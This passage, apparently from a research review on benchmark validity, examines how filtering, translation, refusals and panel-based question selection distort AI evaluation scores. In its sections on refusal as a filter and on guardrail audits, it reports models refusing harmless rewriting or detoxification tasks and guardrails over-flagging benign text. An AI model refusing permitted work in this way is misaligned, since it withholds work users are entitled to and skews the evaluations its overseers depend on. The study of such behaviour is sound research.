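The calculation shows only what could have happened. Russo and colleagues report no scores for the discarded posts, and the GPT models may well lead on those too. But that lead depends on at least one other choice. The published comparison lets the models' answers vary at random, and when that randomness is set to zero, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Opus 3 tie at 0.34.

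The discarded stories are most of the evidence if the conclusion is meant to cover the moral problems people bring to such forums, but irrelevant if it covers only stories that don't resemble the forum's usual posts. The team discarded them to guard against memorised verdicts, although it also notes that the posts date from after the GPT models' training data ended. The discarded posts could therefore have provided a fair test for those models, at least.

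### Why reweighting cannot replace what is gone

A common remedy for a lopsided sample is to give more weight to under-represented groups. In the housing example, counting each of the 60 kept posts about racist abuse as 1.67 posts and each of the other kept posts as 1.05 restores the original proportions.

This works if the 60 kept posts resemble the 40 discarded ones. But suppose the filter removed every post that quotes a slur and kept those that describe abuse in milder words. The extra weight then makes the mild posts stand in for the removed ones. If Ash refuses to discuss any text that contains a slur, weighting the kept posts can't reveal this, because none of them contains a slur. More generally, Li notes that weights can correct for items that had a low chance of selection, but not for items that a rule was certain to exclude.

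The limit also affects proposals to make safety scores more realistic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies each failure rate by how often such requests occur in real use. A model that refuses 90% of requests for sexual content and 90% of those for violent or extremist content looks equally safe on both, but the expected number of harmful answers differs about tenfold. This calculation needs a failure rate for every category, so it can't include a category if a filter has removed all of its items.

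### Noise that looks like fairness

Random damage to test items usually lowers scores on an accuracy test, which may prompt someone to investigate, but on a bias test it can make a model look less biased. Many bias tests offer a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped ending to a sentence and count how often a model prefers the stereotyped one, so 50% means no overall preference.

Suppose a model prefers the stereotype on 70% of the English items, and a translator garbles 40% of the items so badly that the model chooses at random on them. Its score falls to 62% (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50). A second model's score falls from 60% to 56%. Both models look fairer although neither has changed, and the gap between them shrinks from ten points to six. Random errors in single items systematically shift the average towards 50%, and the shift is larger for the more biased model.

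In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) scored ten models on translated items. The models preferred the stereotyped ending on 63% of the English items but only 51% of the Swahili ones. Kumar gives three possible explanations: the models may have a weaker preference for stereotypes in Swahili, they may have equally strong preferences that follow a different pattern and cancel out, or the translated items may measure those preferences with more noise.

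A lower average score can mean that a model is indifferent or that its preferences in opposite directions cancel out, so Kumar also measured how far each item's score lay from the neutral point in either direction. In most of the languages, this distance was about the same as in English, so the models had not simply become indifferent. But Kumar could not rule out that they were reacting to accidents of wording in the translations. The lower scores are therefore poor evidence that the models are fairer.

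### Is the ranking enough?

A benchmark builder might answer that people use benchmarks to choose between models, so only the order matters. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give this answer some support in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, where they argue that a conclusion depends on assumptions as well as scores, and that researchers should narrow it when the evidence undermines those assumptions. Changing "Ash is 80% safe" to "Ash is safer than Birch" narrows the conclusion in this way, and the new claim doesn't require assuming that the level shift is zero.

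The answer is reasonable for a buyer choosing among models that differ clearly. It is weaker for models in the middle of a table, where the safety studies found most of the reversals, and some decisions need more than a ranking.

Safety thresholds are the clearest case. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific work by AI agents, three models graded the work of nine and ranked them in nearly the same order. Two of the graders each gave two models a mark of 8 or higher, but the third gave none that high. If a company required an 8 before release, the choice of grader would determine whether any model qualified. A summariser that made every item slightly easier could also change how many models qualified without changing their ranking.

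Comparisons between languages fail for a related reason. The level shift from translation cancels when two models take the same Spanish test, but not when one model's Spanish score is compared with its English score. Each version of the test has its own level shift, and the difference between those shifts remains after subtracting the scores. Translation errors could account for the entire gap between languages even if every model held the same rank in both.

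Altered data can also create a false difference between groups of people. Suppose a summariser drops legally important facts from 5% of ordinary tenancy posts and 20% of those that report discrimination. All models will then seem to give worse advice to tenants who face discrimination, even if they would advise both groups equally well from the original posts. Even a correct ranking of the models for each group would not show whether the difference in treatment is real.

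Altered data can also distort comparisons between models and people. If the Reddit retellings moved every model's verdicts away from the human ones by the same amount, the models would still be ranked correctly, but they would appear to diverge from people more than they do.

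## Audits of filters for harmful text

A filter for harmful text is often the first step in turning forum posts or chat logs into a benchmark. Researchers have rarely audited such filters in benchmark pipelines. Most audits cover the usual uses of the same tools, which are cleaning web text for training language models and blocking harmful messages in chat products.

### How a filter decides

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes any text that contains a listed word. For example, it would delete a nurse's post that quotes a landlord's slur if the slur is on the list.

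A toxicity filter uses a small classifier trained on texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless. The classifier scores each new text, and the filter removes those that score above a cut-off, which is a matter of judgement. *StreamingQA* (2022), a benchmark of questions about the news, used Perspective API, a common toxicity scorer, and tuned a separate cut-off for each kind of toxicity, from 0.55 for severe toxicity to 0.90 for threats.

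A guardrail is a language model trained to label text safe or unsafe according to a list of harm categories, usually included in its prompt. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on Meta's first such model, reports adapting the model to other organisations' categories by briefly describing them in the prompt.

All these filters remove some harmless text and keep some harmful text. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of a million real chats, reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5% of them, and warns that it may have missed many more.

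### Seven systems on the same sentences

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters and three guardrails on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two filters were blocklists, one of sexual vocabulary from Shutterstock and one of slurs from Hatebase. The other two were HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, and a classifier used to help clean Dolma, an open training dataset. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which was released with a safety benchmark. The team collected 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged and 257,210 that none flagged.

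The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but Llama Guard scored only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard, so a builder who swaps one guardrail for another can expect to keep a noticeably different set of sentences. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more closely with the Shutterstock word list, at about 0.50, than with Llama Guard. This does not prove that they ignore context, since sentences with sexual words are often pornographic.

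The table gives the percentage of sentences mentioning each group that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
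| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

The Shutterstock list and the three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people and women much more often than mentions of the comparison groups. The largest gap was for Central Americans. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning them, against 26.2% for other regions. The remaining three filters showed little of this pattern and sometimes reversed it, so the paper's figures do not fully support its conclusion that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups. Another exception is that Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people slightly less often than mentions of men.

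Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. One of these, which the Dolma classifier had flagged, described how doctors examine warts. An annotator objected that removing it would deprive people with warts of useful health information.

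The audit also used Llama Guard and MD-Judge to look for harmful text in the sentences that no filter had flagged. About a third of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts were for private information, which none of the four filters is designed to detect. MD-Judge placed 2,948 of the sentences in a category that covers hate speech and other toxic language, which three of the filters are supposed to catch.

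But nobody checked those 2,948 verdicts by hand. In the smaller sample, the students would have kept 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged. If that rate held here, they would have removed only about 260 of the 2,948 sentences. The guardrails' apparent over-flagging therefore weakens the evidence that filters miss harmful text.

### What the flag rates measure

The rates for each group come only from sentences that at least one filter flagged. This makes them far higher than the rates in ordinary web text and can create a false difference between groups.

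Suppose two filters each process 10,000 sentences about group 1 and 10,000 about group 2. Filter A flags 100 sentences about each group, so it treats them alike. Filter B flags a different 100 sentences about group 1 but only 25 about group 2. Among the sentences flagged by either filter, filter A's rate is 100 out of 200 (50%) for group 1 and 100 out of 125 (80%) for group 2. Some of the Shutterstock list's apparent bias could arise in this way. The guardrails' rates could be skewed similarly, because two of the guardrails tend to agree with that list.

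A sentence can also mention a group alongside words that would trigger a filter anyway. Nearly all the flagged Central American sentences contain a word from the sexual list, which suggests that many came from pornography or escort advertising. The guardrails may therefore have flagged the sexual content rather than the nationality. A test that changed only the nationality in each sentence could separate the two explanations, but Stranisci and colleagues did not run one.

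There are also reasons to be cautious about the students' verdicts. The team chose the 500 sentences to include many on which the systems disagreed, so obvious abuse is probably under-represented, and the share of flagged text worth keeping may be well below 90% overall. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, a kappa of 0.46. Annotators from other backgrounds might have judged the sentences differently.

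### Removal rates in ordinary web text

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took five samples of unfiltered web text, each with about 103,000 documents. They identified the people named in the documents and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They then applied seven filters and counted how many mentions of these people the filters removed.

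All five filters removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, while the Dolma classifier removed 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively. For Perspective API, the difference was only 0.02 percentage points. Subject matter explains part of the gap, since the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

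The effect of unequal flag rates depends on how much the filter removes overall. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items mention a group, and a filter flags 40% of them and 20% of the rest. It keeps 120 of the 200 and 640 of the other 800, so the group's share falls from 20% to 120/760, or 15.8%. If s is the group's original share, a its flag rate and b the flag rate for everything else, then:

> share after filtering = s(1 − a) / [s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

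With flag rates of 4% and 2%, the filter is still twice as likely to flag the group, but the group's share falls only to 19.7%. The Shutterstock list's removal rates are about this size. The study's counts imply that the list reduced Western women's share of all mentions from 17.3% to 17.0%. An overall change this small can still hide the near-complete loss of a narrow subject, such as tenancy questions from sex workers.

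The remaining two filters selected for quality. One kept documents that resembled Wikipedia articles, and the other kept documents that resembled pages Reddit users had recommended. The Reddit filter removed 45% of the sentences but kept 69% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the text after filtering than before. Removing badly written posts from a benchmark is therefore unlikely to remove much abuse.

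### Reclaimed slurs

Members of some communities use slurs that target their own group as terms of pride or affection, a practice linguists call reclaiming. Whether such a word is abusive depends on who says it to whom, and a single post often doesn't reveal that.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts containing one of three slurs. They asked members of the targeted communities whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the community, and if its author did not. Perspective API's scores were closer to the answers for an outside author. For posts with the n-word, the scores differed from the share of members who would report the post by an average of 0.42 for an insider and 0.14 for an outsider, on a scale from 0 to 1.

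Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight newer systems, including four built for moderation, on the same posts. The systems agreed poorly with the community members' majority verdict (kappas from −0.10 to 0.30), and for the n-word nearly every system had a kappa below zero. WildGuard, a guardrail designed for requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use and almost every hostile one, much as a blocklist would.

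Explaining reclaimed use in the prompt brought some models closer to the community's judgments and moved others further away. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, but its scores fell for hostile uses as well as reclaimed ones, so the new prompt also made it more likely to let abuse through.

The community members often disagreed, so their majority verdict is an unreliable standard for judging the filters. This matters less for WildGuard, which barely distinguished between the posts.

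### From training data to benchmarks

Benchmark builders use some of the same tools. Besides *StreamingQA*, *MM-Eval* (2024), a multilingual test of models that grade answers, passed the generated responses in its safety section through OpenAI's moderation tool. Builders can also use data that others have filtered. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) started from the part of a large chat collection that earlier researchers had classed as non-toxic, then removed more chats that contained "toxic strings". The tendencies that the audits found, such as flagging sexual vocabulary and misclassifying reclaimed slurs, are therefore likely to affect benchmarks too.

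The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on the source data. A tenancy forum contains far fewer escort advertisements than the open web. *StreamingQA* lost only about 0.57% of its questions to its toxicity filter, but a forum for survivors of abuse could lose far more. By Li's identity, a loss as small as *StreamingQA*'s could reverse one model's lead over another only if the lead was below about 0.6 percentage points.

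Benchmark builders can also give a model the whole post and an instruction to keep reports of abuse, whereas the systems in the main audit received only single sentences. This should prevent some errors, although instructions alone appeared unreliable in the slur audit. But removals matter more in a benchmark, which may have only ten items about a group, than in a training set, which can lose thousands of sentences about that group and still contain plenty.

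### Refusal as an unannounced filter

When a model refuses to reword or translate a text and the builders then drop it, the refusal also filters the benchmark. This can happen without anyone deciding what the benchmark should contain, unlike deliberate filtering, such as removing questions that most models get wrong.

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, prompted GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 11,905 hateful social media posts without the hate, a task researchers call detoxification. The model refused 4,103 posts at first. A different prompt recovered 474 of these, and the team dropped the 3,629 that the model still refused, 30% of the source data. They released the remaining 8,276 pairs of posts and rewrites as ParaDeHate, a detoxification benchmark.

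Yuan and colleagues argue that the dropped texts may be meaningless or impossible to make harmless, and that human annotators on an earlier project also left some texts out. This may be true of some posts, but a model may refuse because of the subject alone, whereas a person can try to find a harmless version before giving up. The 474 recovered posts show that an initial refusal did not mean the task was impossible.

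The paper does not break down the refused posts by target, but a follow-up study that shares two of its researchers gives some indication. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to detoxify three English collections, two of which had supplied about 15% of ParaDeHate's posts. The refused texts were generally more toxic than average. The share of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refusals as in the data overall. The ratio was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender.

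If the refusals in ParaDeHate followed this pattern, the benchmark under-represents hatred based on nationality and religion. The ratios are approximate because a model assigned the categories and the team also counted rewrites with moral advice as refusals.

Similar losses can occur in safety tests. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined whether models refuse harmful requests that mix English with Chinese or Spanish. They analysed a request only if a language model judged that all nine of its versions preserved the original intent.

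Of the 17 chemical and biological requests that reached this check, 14 dropped out, and the checking model had returned empty replies for 105 of their versions. The paper doesn't establish why, but a safety block is a likely explanation. In contrast, 39 of 40 cybercrime requests survived. All 28 copyright requests dropped out because the model marked them as having lost their intent. It did so even for 24 English versions that were identical to the originals. Zhou and colleagues publish these counts, so readers can tell which subjects the results barely cover.

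Builders must also find the refusals before they can count them. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), another detoxification dataset, used a specially trained classifier to find and remove them. A simple search can miss some. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found that their search had missed 20 refusals because the model had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe. During preprocessing, the same mistake could leave a refusal in the benchmark as a test item.

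Kashif and colleagues mainly study refusals by the models under test. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans but 20 of 60 about Americans. As Jo and Wilson also point out, evaluators often discard refusals as missing data, which hides this kind of unequal treatment. When a benchmark's items depend on what the model preparing it refuses, the unequal treatment affects every model later tested on that benchmark.

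### What a benchmark loses

The effect on scores depends on what the benchmark tests. ParaDeHate leaves out the posts that GPT-4o-mini refused to rewrite. If those posts had been kept and counted as failures, GPT-4o-mini could have scored at most about 70%, and other models that often refuse such requests would probably have lost points too. Dropping the posts raises these models' scores relative to models that attempt every text.

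In a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the same loss could lower scores, because the most blatant requests may be the easiest to recognise. The loss also makes rare but serious failures harder to detect. For example, a model that complies with a third of all requests about chemical and biological weapons would have about a 30% chance of refusing every such request and appearing safe if only three were left in the test, but about a one in a thousand chance if 17 were left.

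A bias benchmark loses comparisons between groups, so unequal treatment of nationalities, for example, may barely affect a model's score.

Builders can avoid some of these losses by using a tool that doesn't refuse. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) used Google's conventional translation service for all training texts that a guardrail classed as unsafe. In a benchmark, though, different systems would then have translated the harmful and harmless items, which could explain a difference in scores between the two groups. Im and colleagues instead translated English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o-mini detoxify them and translated the results back. Refusals on one dataset fell from 11.8% to 1.1%, but each translation can change the wording and soften abuse.

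## Experiments on filtering questions by model answers

A popular benchmark stops separating the leading models once they all score highly, and *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes this happening to MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and most of the best models from the first half of 2024 still scored between 86% and 87%. The replacement benchmark, also called MMLU-Pro, leaves out questions that weak models could already answer and adds harder questions and more answer options. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4-Turbo was 1 point on MMLU and 9 points on MMLU-Pro.

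Benchmark builders often use a panel filter to find easy questions. A group of models answers every candidate question, and the builders keep or drop each one according to how many models got it right. Wang and colleagues used eight small models and dropped any question that more than four answered correctly, which removed 5,886 questions. BigCodeBench-Hard, a subset of the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, includes only tasks that fewer than half of its panel solved and that met other criteria.

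*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter rule. Experts submitted difficult academic questions, which went to human reviewers only if leading models of the time failed them (or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing). More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter.

A panel filter selects questions by how models answer them, whereas a toxicity filter selects them by their wording. The benchmark also scores models' answers, so when a model from the panel is tested, its own mistakes have already affected which questions are included.

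### Filtering against one model

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied an earlier method that filters questions against a single model, called the adversary. They used 18 models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and four English datasets that test inference and common sense. For each adversary, an algorithm called AFLite trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the texts. It removed the questions that enough of these classifiers got right, then repeated this on the rest. The team scored all 18 models on the remaining questions.

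Filtering against stronger adversaries generally left harder questions. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering against the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The order of the models also depended on which adversary the team used. Part of this may be harmless, because when filtering squeezes all the scores into a narrow band just above guessing, a handful of answers can move a model several places. But that can't easily explain the model-specific shift against models that shared a pretrained base with the adversary, which usually fell several places and never rose.

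The filter also disproportionately kept MNLI questions on which the five annotators disagreed. Some of these questions may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. A ranking based on the remaining questions partly measures how often each model matches the majority label on disputed ones.

Phang and colleagues suggested that filtering against several different models might spread the damage more evenly, but they did not test this. They expected that such filtering would still select disputed questions.

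### Why a member's vote cannot help it

Li worked out exactly how being on a panel affects a model's score. Suppose the team building the invented tenancy benchmark uses a panel of four models, Ash, Cedar, Elm and Oak, and drops every question that at least two of them answer correctly. The table shows what happens to a question.

| Correct answers from Cedar, Elm and Oak | If Ash is wrong | If Ash is right |
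|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | Kept |
| One | Kept | Dropped |
| Two or three | Dropped | Dropped |

Ash's answer matters only when exactly one of the others is right. In that case, the filter drops the question if Ash got it right and keeps it otherwise.

Suppose now that Birch takes Ash's place on the panel, and that the new panel keeps 100 questions, of which Ash answers 40 correctly. Putting Ash back changes whether a question is kept only if the question is at the threshold and the two models differ on it. In this example, five questions that Ash got right and Birch got wrong leave the set, and five that Ash got wrong and Birch got right enter it. Ash now answers 35 of the 100 questions correctly, a loss of five percentage points.

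In general, let x be Ash's score on the questions that Birch's panel keeps. If e questions enter when Ash returns, l questions leave, and the resulting set has N questions, then:

> Ash's loss = [e × x + l × (1 − x)] / N

Neither term can be negative, because x lies between 0 and 1. Ash's vote can therefore lower Ash's score but never raise it, regardless of the other models, the threshold or the questions. Li calls this loss the own-vote penalty.

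The proof requires that the answers used for voting are also the answers scored. This matters for Humanity's Last Exam, which kept a short-answer question only if every model on its panel answered it incorrectly. Each model would therefore score zero on these questions if those same answers were scored. In the published evaluation the models scored low but not zero, and Phan and colleagues attribute the nonzero scores to chance variation between attempts. They describe the low scores as "partially by design" and caution that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

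To build *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) revised or replaced reasoning tasks until two of Google's Gemini models each scored below 70%. They concede that the benchmark may not allow a fair comparison between those two models and others.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) applied a similar rule in *OR-Bench*, a safety test that measures how often models refuse harmless requests. From 80,000 requests they selected about 1,000 hard ones, each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models. Within most model families, the models ranked in the same order on both sets. But Llama-2-70b refused slightly less often than the two smaller Llama-2 models on the full set and more often on the hard one. Cui and colleagues suspect that their selection method caused this. Because the rule favours large models, the 70b model's refusals may have counted towards the selection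 when the smaller models' refusals did not. If so, Li's argument would predict a change in this direction.

### How large the penalty is

The algebra gives only the direction of the penalty, so Li measured its size using stored answers from more than 120 models on BigCodeBench and 75 on MMLU, drawing 100 random panels at each panel size. Replacing any member can make the kept questions easier or harder, so Li compared two replacements. The same outside model took the place of the member under study in one and of a different member in the other.

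With eight models on the panel, a member lost an average of 4.07 points on BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU. A loss of 4.07 points would be just enough to erase Ash's four-point lead over Birch in the tenancy example. The loss fell to 0.39 points on BigCodeBench with 96 models and to 1.03 on MMLU with 64.

Larger panels reduce the penalty because a single vote is less likely to decide whether a question is kept. Doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty on BigCodeBench, but the penalty fell more slowly on MMLU.

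A panel member's loss is greater when the panel includes other models from its line, and a larger panel did not remove this effect. When Li replaced a member together with the other panel models from its line, the loss on MMLU was 0.25 to 1.26 points greater than when only the member was replaced. With a panel of 64 models, the combined loss was about 1.7 points. Large random panels tend to include more models from the same line, which reduces the benefit of their size.

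Published scores often come from new answers that were not used as votes, so Li also tested whether the penalty extends to such answers. BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats, one with detailed documentation and one with a shorter instruction in ordinary language. Li used eight-model panels' answers to the detailed version as votes, then scored the panel members on the short version. The members lost 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 on the answers used as votes.

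The algebra no longer guarantees a loss, but one occurs if a model tends to fail the same tasks in both formats. So the 1.24 points probably reflect lasting weaknesses that the filter selected, while much of the rest reflects mistakes specific to one set of answers. A model that answers the same prompts again may well lose more than 1.24 points, since its new answers will resemble the old ones more closely.

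Another experiment measured the effect on models that had not voted. Li built eight-model panels in which four of the eight came from one model line. For comparison, Li kept one of those four and replaced the other three with models of similar ability from other lines. The line's non-voting models scored 0.66 points lower on the questions chosen by the concentrated panel, relative to similar models from unaffected lines. Li detected this disadvantage in six of seven lines, and it was always below one point, which the study had defined in advance as small. Only the Qwen line was large enough to test with 16-model panels, and its disadvantage was detectable with eight models but not with 16.

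A developer's models can therefore score slightly lower on a benchmark because its builders used that developer's older models as filters. Choosing filter models from several model lines reduced this disadvantage, but Li did not test whether it made the ranking more accurate. Models from different lines can also share errors, which no choice of lines would remove.

These figures come from two benchmarks and one stored run per model and format. Li drew the panels at random, whereas benchmark builders choose theirs, often picking models that are cheap or strong at the time. Li identified model lines by name, without checking the models themselves. The direction of the own-vote penalty holds for any panel filter that scores the same answers it used to filter the questions, but its size could be quite different in a new benchmark.

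### MMLU-Pro and the descendants of Llama 2

Residual bias can be tested on the panel of eight models that filtered MMLU-Pro's questions. Four were Meta's Llama 2 models, the 7B and 13B versions, each with and without chat training. The others were Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and two versions of Yi-6B. The filter dropped a question only if at least five models answered it correctly, so a question that all four Llama 2 models got wrong always passed, even if the other four got it right.

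The individual votes are not public, so Li compared models' scores on all 14,042 original MMLU questions with their scores on the 6,580 kept in MMLU-Pro. Stored answers existed for five of the eight filter models. On the kept questions, the scores of these five fell by an average of 1.68 points more than those of outside systems with similar accuracy. None of the 53,130 possible groups of five from a comparison pool had a loss that large. Llama-2-13b lost the most, at 5.36 points, while Yi-6B did about a point better than its comparison systems.

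The evidence is weaker for MMLU-Pro in the form people use, which has up to ten answer options. A similar calculation on this version gave a loss of 1.57 points for six filter models, but 14% of comparison groups had a loss at least as large.

Li then checked whether filtering changed the ranking. Among the five filter models and 70 systems not derived from any filter model, 261 of 2,775 pairs had a different leader on the kept questions than on all the questions. Random subsets with as many questions per subject as the kept set changed the leader in only 16 to 39 pairs.

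Most of this reordering involved systems that scored close to chance on the kept questions. The 31 unrelated systems that scored below 40% on the full set scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the kept set, where guessing gives 25%. Their order on the kept set is therefore mostly noise, much as Phang and colleagues had suggested for their own results. Li counted a reversal as established only if one model clearly led on the full set and the other clearly led on the kept set, after allowing for the number of pairs tested. None of these 2,775 pairs met that standard.

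The result changed when Li added 79 systems descended from the filter models. Li then found 36 established reversals, and in every one the model that lost its lead was descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. This is the best evidence that a released benchmark's panel may have affected models outside it.

Difficulty could also explain the result, since hard questions might expose weaknesses in Llama 2 models however the questions were selected. Li therefore drew further random subsets that matched the kept questions in subject, estimated difficulty and the position of the correct answer. Li compared 770 pairs, each made up of a descendant of Llama-2-7b and an unrelated system. The matched subsets changed which of the two scored higher in 34 to 44 pairs, while the kept questions did so in 315. Difficulty as Li measured it therefore accounts for only a small part of the effect, although the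 matched subsets were still up to about two points easier than the kept questions.

Questions also went missing for reasons other than the filter. Experts later discarded faulty ones, and Li's text matching counts a reworded question as missing. Of the 7,462 original questions missing from MMLU-Pro, the filter reportedly removed 5,886, so other causes account for nearly 1,600. MMLU-Pro's release doesn't show which step removed which question, so Li could not attribute the reversals to the panel alone.

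### Where the order held

Among systems that score well above guessing, MMLU-Pro's selection of questions changed the ranking no more than random selection might. Li found 35 unrelated and filter systems that scored at least 30% on the kept questions. Of the 595 pairs of these systems, 7 changed order, compared with 1 to 8 for random subsets. Li chose the 30% cut-off after seeing the results, but the more closely matched subsets gave a similar result, with 3 of 241 pairs changing order against an expected 1 to 5.

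Reordering is less of a concern when comparing strong models on MMLU-Pro, because GPT-4o already scored 72.6% when the benchmark came out, far above the range where Li found the excess reordering. It is more of a concern for a new benchmark that filters its questions with a panel of today's leading models, because the filtering would push those models' scores towards the floor.

BigCodeBench-Hard, another benchmark made with a real panel filter, reordered models no more than a random subset of the same size would. It keeps 148 of 1,140 tasks, so by the excluded-share identity a model with a small lead on them could still trail on the full benchmark. Li established no such reversal among 11,628 pairs of models. The leader on the subset differed from the leader on the full benchmark in 935 pairs, about 8%, which is within the range of 615 to 975 for random subsets of 148 tasks.

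That result doesn't rule out a penalty for panel members. With only 148 tasks and thousands of comparisons, the test could detect only large reversals, and a count over all pairs could hide a loss of a point or two for a few models. The result does show that a strict difficulty filter can leave a ranking mostly unchanged.

SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, the two shortened versions of SWE-bench on which Li established no reversals, were made without a panel. Lite consists of 300 programming tasks selected by rules about their scope, and people reviewed the tasks for Verified to check that they were valid. Only four pairs of systems changed order on Lite and two on Verified, and both counts are within the range for random subsets. These results show that systems can keep their order through heavy selection when their answers play no part in it.

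*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024), which filtered MMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA, also reports that the models kept their relative ranking. They gave identical answers less often after filtering, so the remaining questions distinguished them better.

Adjacent models can swap places even when a ranking is stable overall. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026), Zheng and Yang shortened five benchmarks by keeping the half of the questions on which model families differed least, after adjusting for ability. They chose the questions using models from one half of the publishers and scored models from the other half, so no model affected the choice of questions it was scored on. They also kept the mix of subjects and difficulty the same.

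The overall rankings changed little, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.95. But among pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order on four of the benchmarks. Random selections of the same number of questions typically reversed 11% to 25% of such pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, filtering reversed no more pairs than random selection did. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

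Zheng and Yang's results show that the choice of questions can decide which of two nearly equal models comes first, even when neither model's answers influenced that choice. Zheng and Yang did not filter by difficulty, so their percentages cannot be used to predict what a panel filter would do.

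## Before-and-after tests of summaries and rewrites

Many studies have compared texts before and after a model summarised or reworded them, but few have given both versions to the same model to see whether its answer changes.

### How an accurate summary can mislead

Framing is the slant a text gives to events through emphasis, omission and wording. The invented summary of the nurse's post changed the framing by dropping "no notice" and calling an intrusion a "dispute". Emphasis can also change the framing, even when every sentence is true. If a post describes a month without heating and mentions one late rent payment, "A tenant who paid rent late complains about the heating" includes both facts but puts the late payment first.

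Summarisers may also favour the early part of a text, which matters when the decisive fact comes at the end. Changing the narrator can make one party's claim read like an established fact, as when "I told him about the heating three times" becomes "the tenant reported the problem three times". Removing dialect or emotion takes away clues about who is asking and how urgent the problem is. A tested model might reasonably give different advice if a rewrite leaves out "I'm scared to go home".

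### Framing in news summaries

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 short summaries of BBC News articles. The summaries came from 27 systems, ranging from early ones such as GPT-2 and BART to GPT-4, Claude and Llama. In one example, a human-written summary states that burgers and sausages in South Africa contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat. A system's summary of the same article describes a country hit by "a growing scandal".

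Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert in framing analysis then labelled 320 of the summaries, settling doubtful cases with a second expert. The models' votes agreed fairly well with these labels (kappa = 0.62). The experts confirmed 77.8% of the "framed" votes and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had classified as unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used both rates to correct their totals. For example, if the models classified 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected estimate would be 60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163, or about 53.

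After this correction, nearly all the larger models framed political news more often than the human-written summaries did, at a human rate of about 53%. Many also exceeded the human rate of 31% for health and science. Smaller models often fell below the human rates, but Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that these models' summaries were too poorly written to convey a slant. Models with extra training on this set of human summaries framed the news less than their base versions did, so examples of the desired style may help.

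The comparison with human summaries does not show where the framing came from, because a framed summary may have preserved a slant already in the BBC article rather than introduced one. The correction is also less certain for the human summaries, because the experts labelled only model-written ones. If the voting models make different mistakes on journalists' prose, the estimated gap between people and models could be too large or too small.

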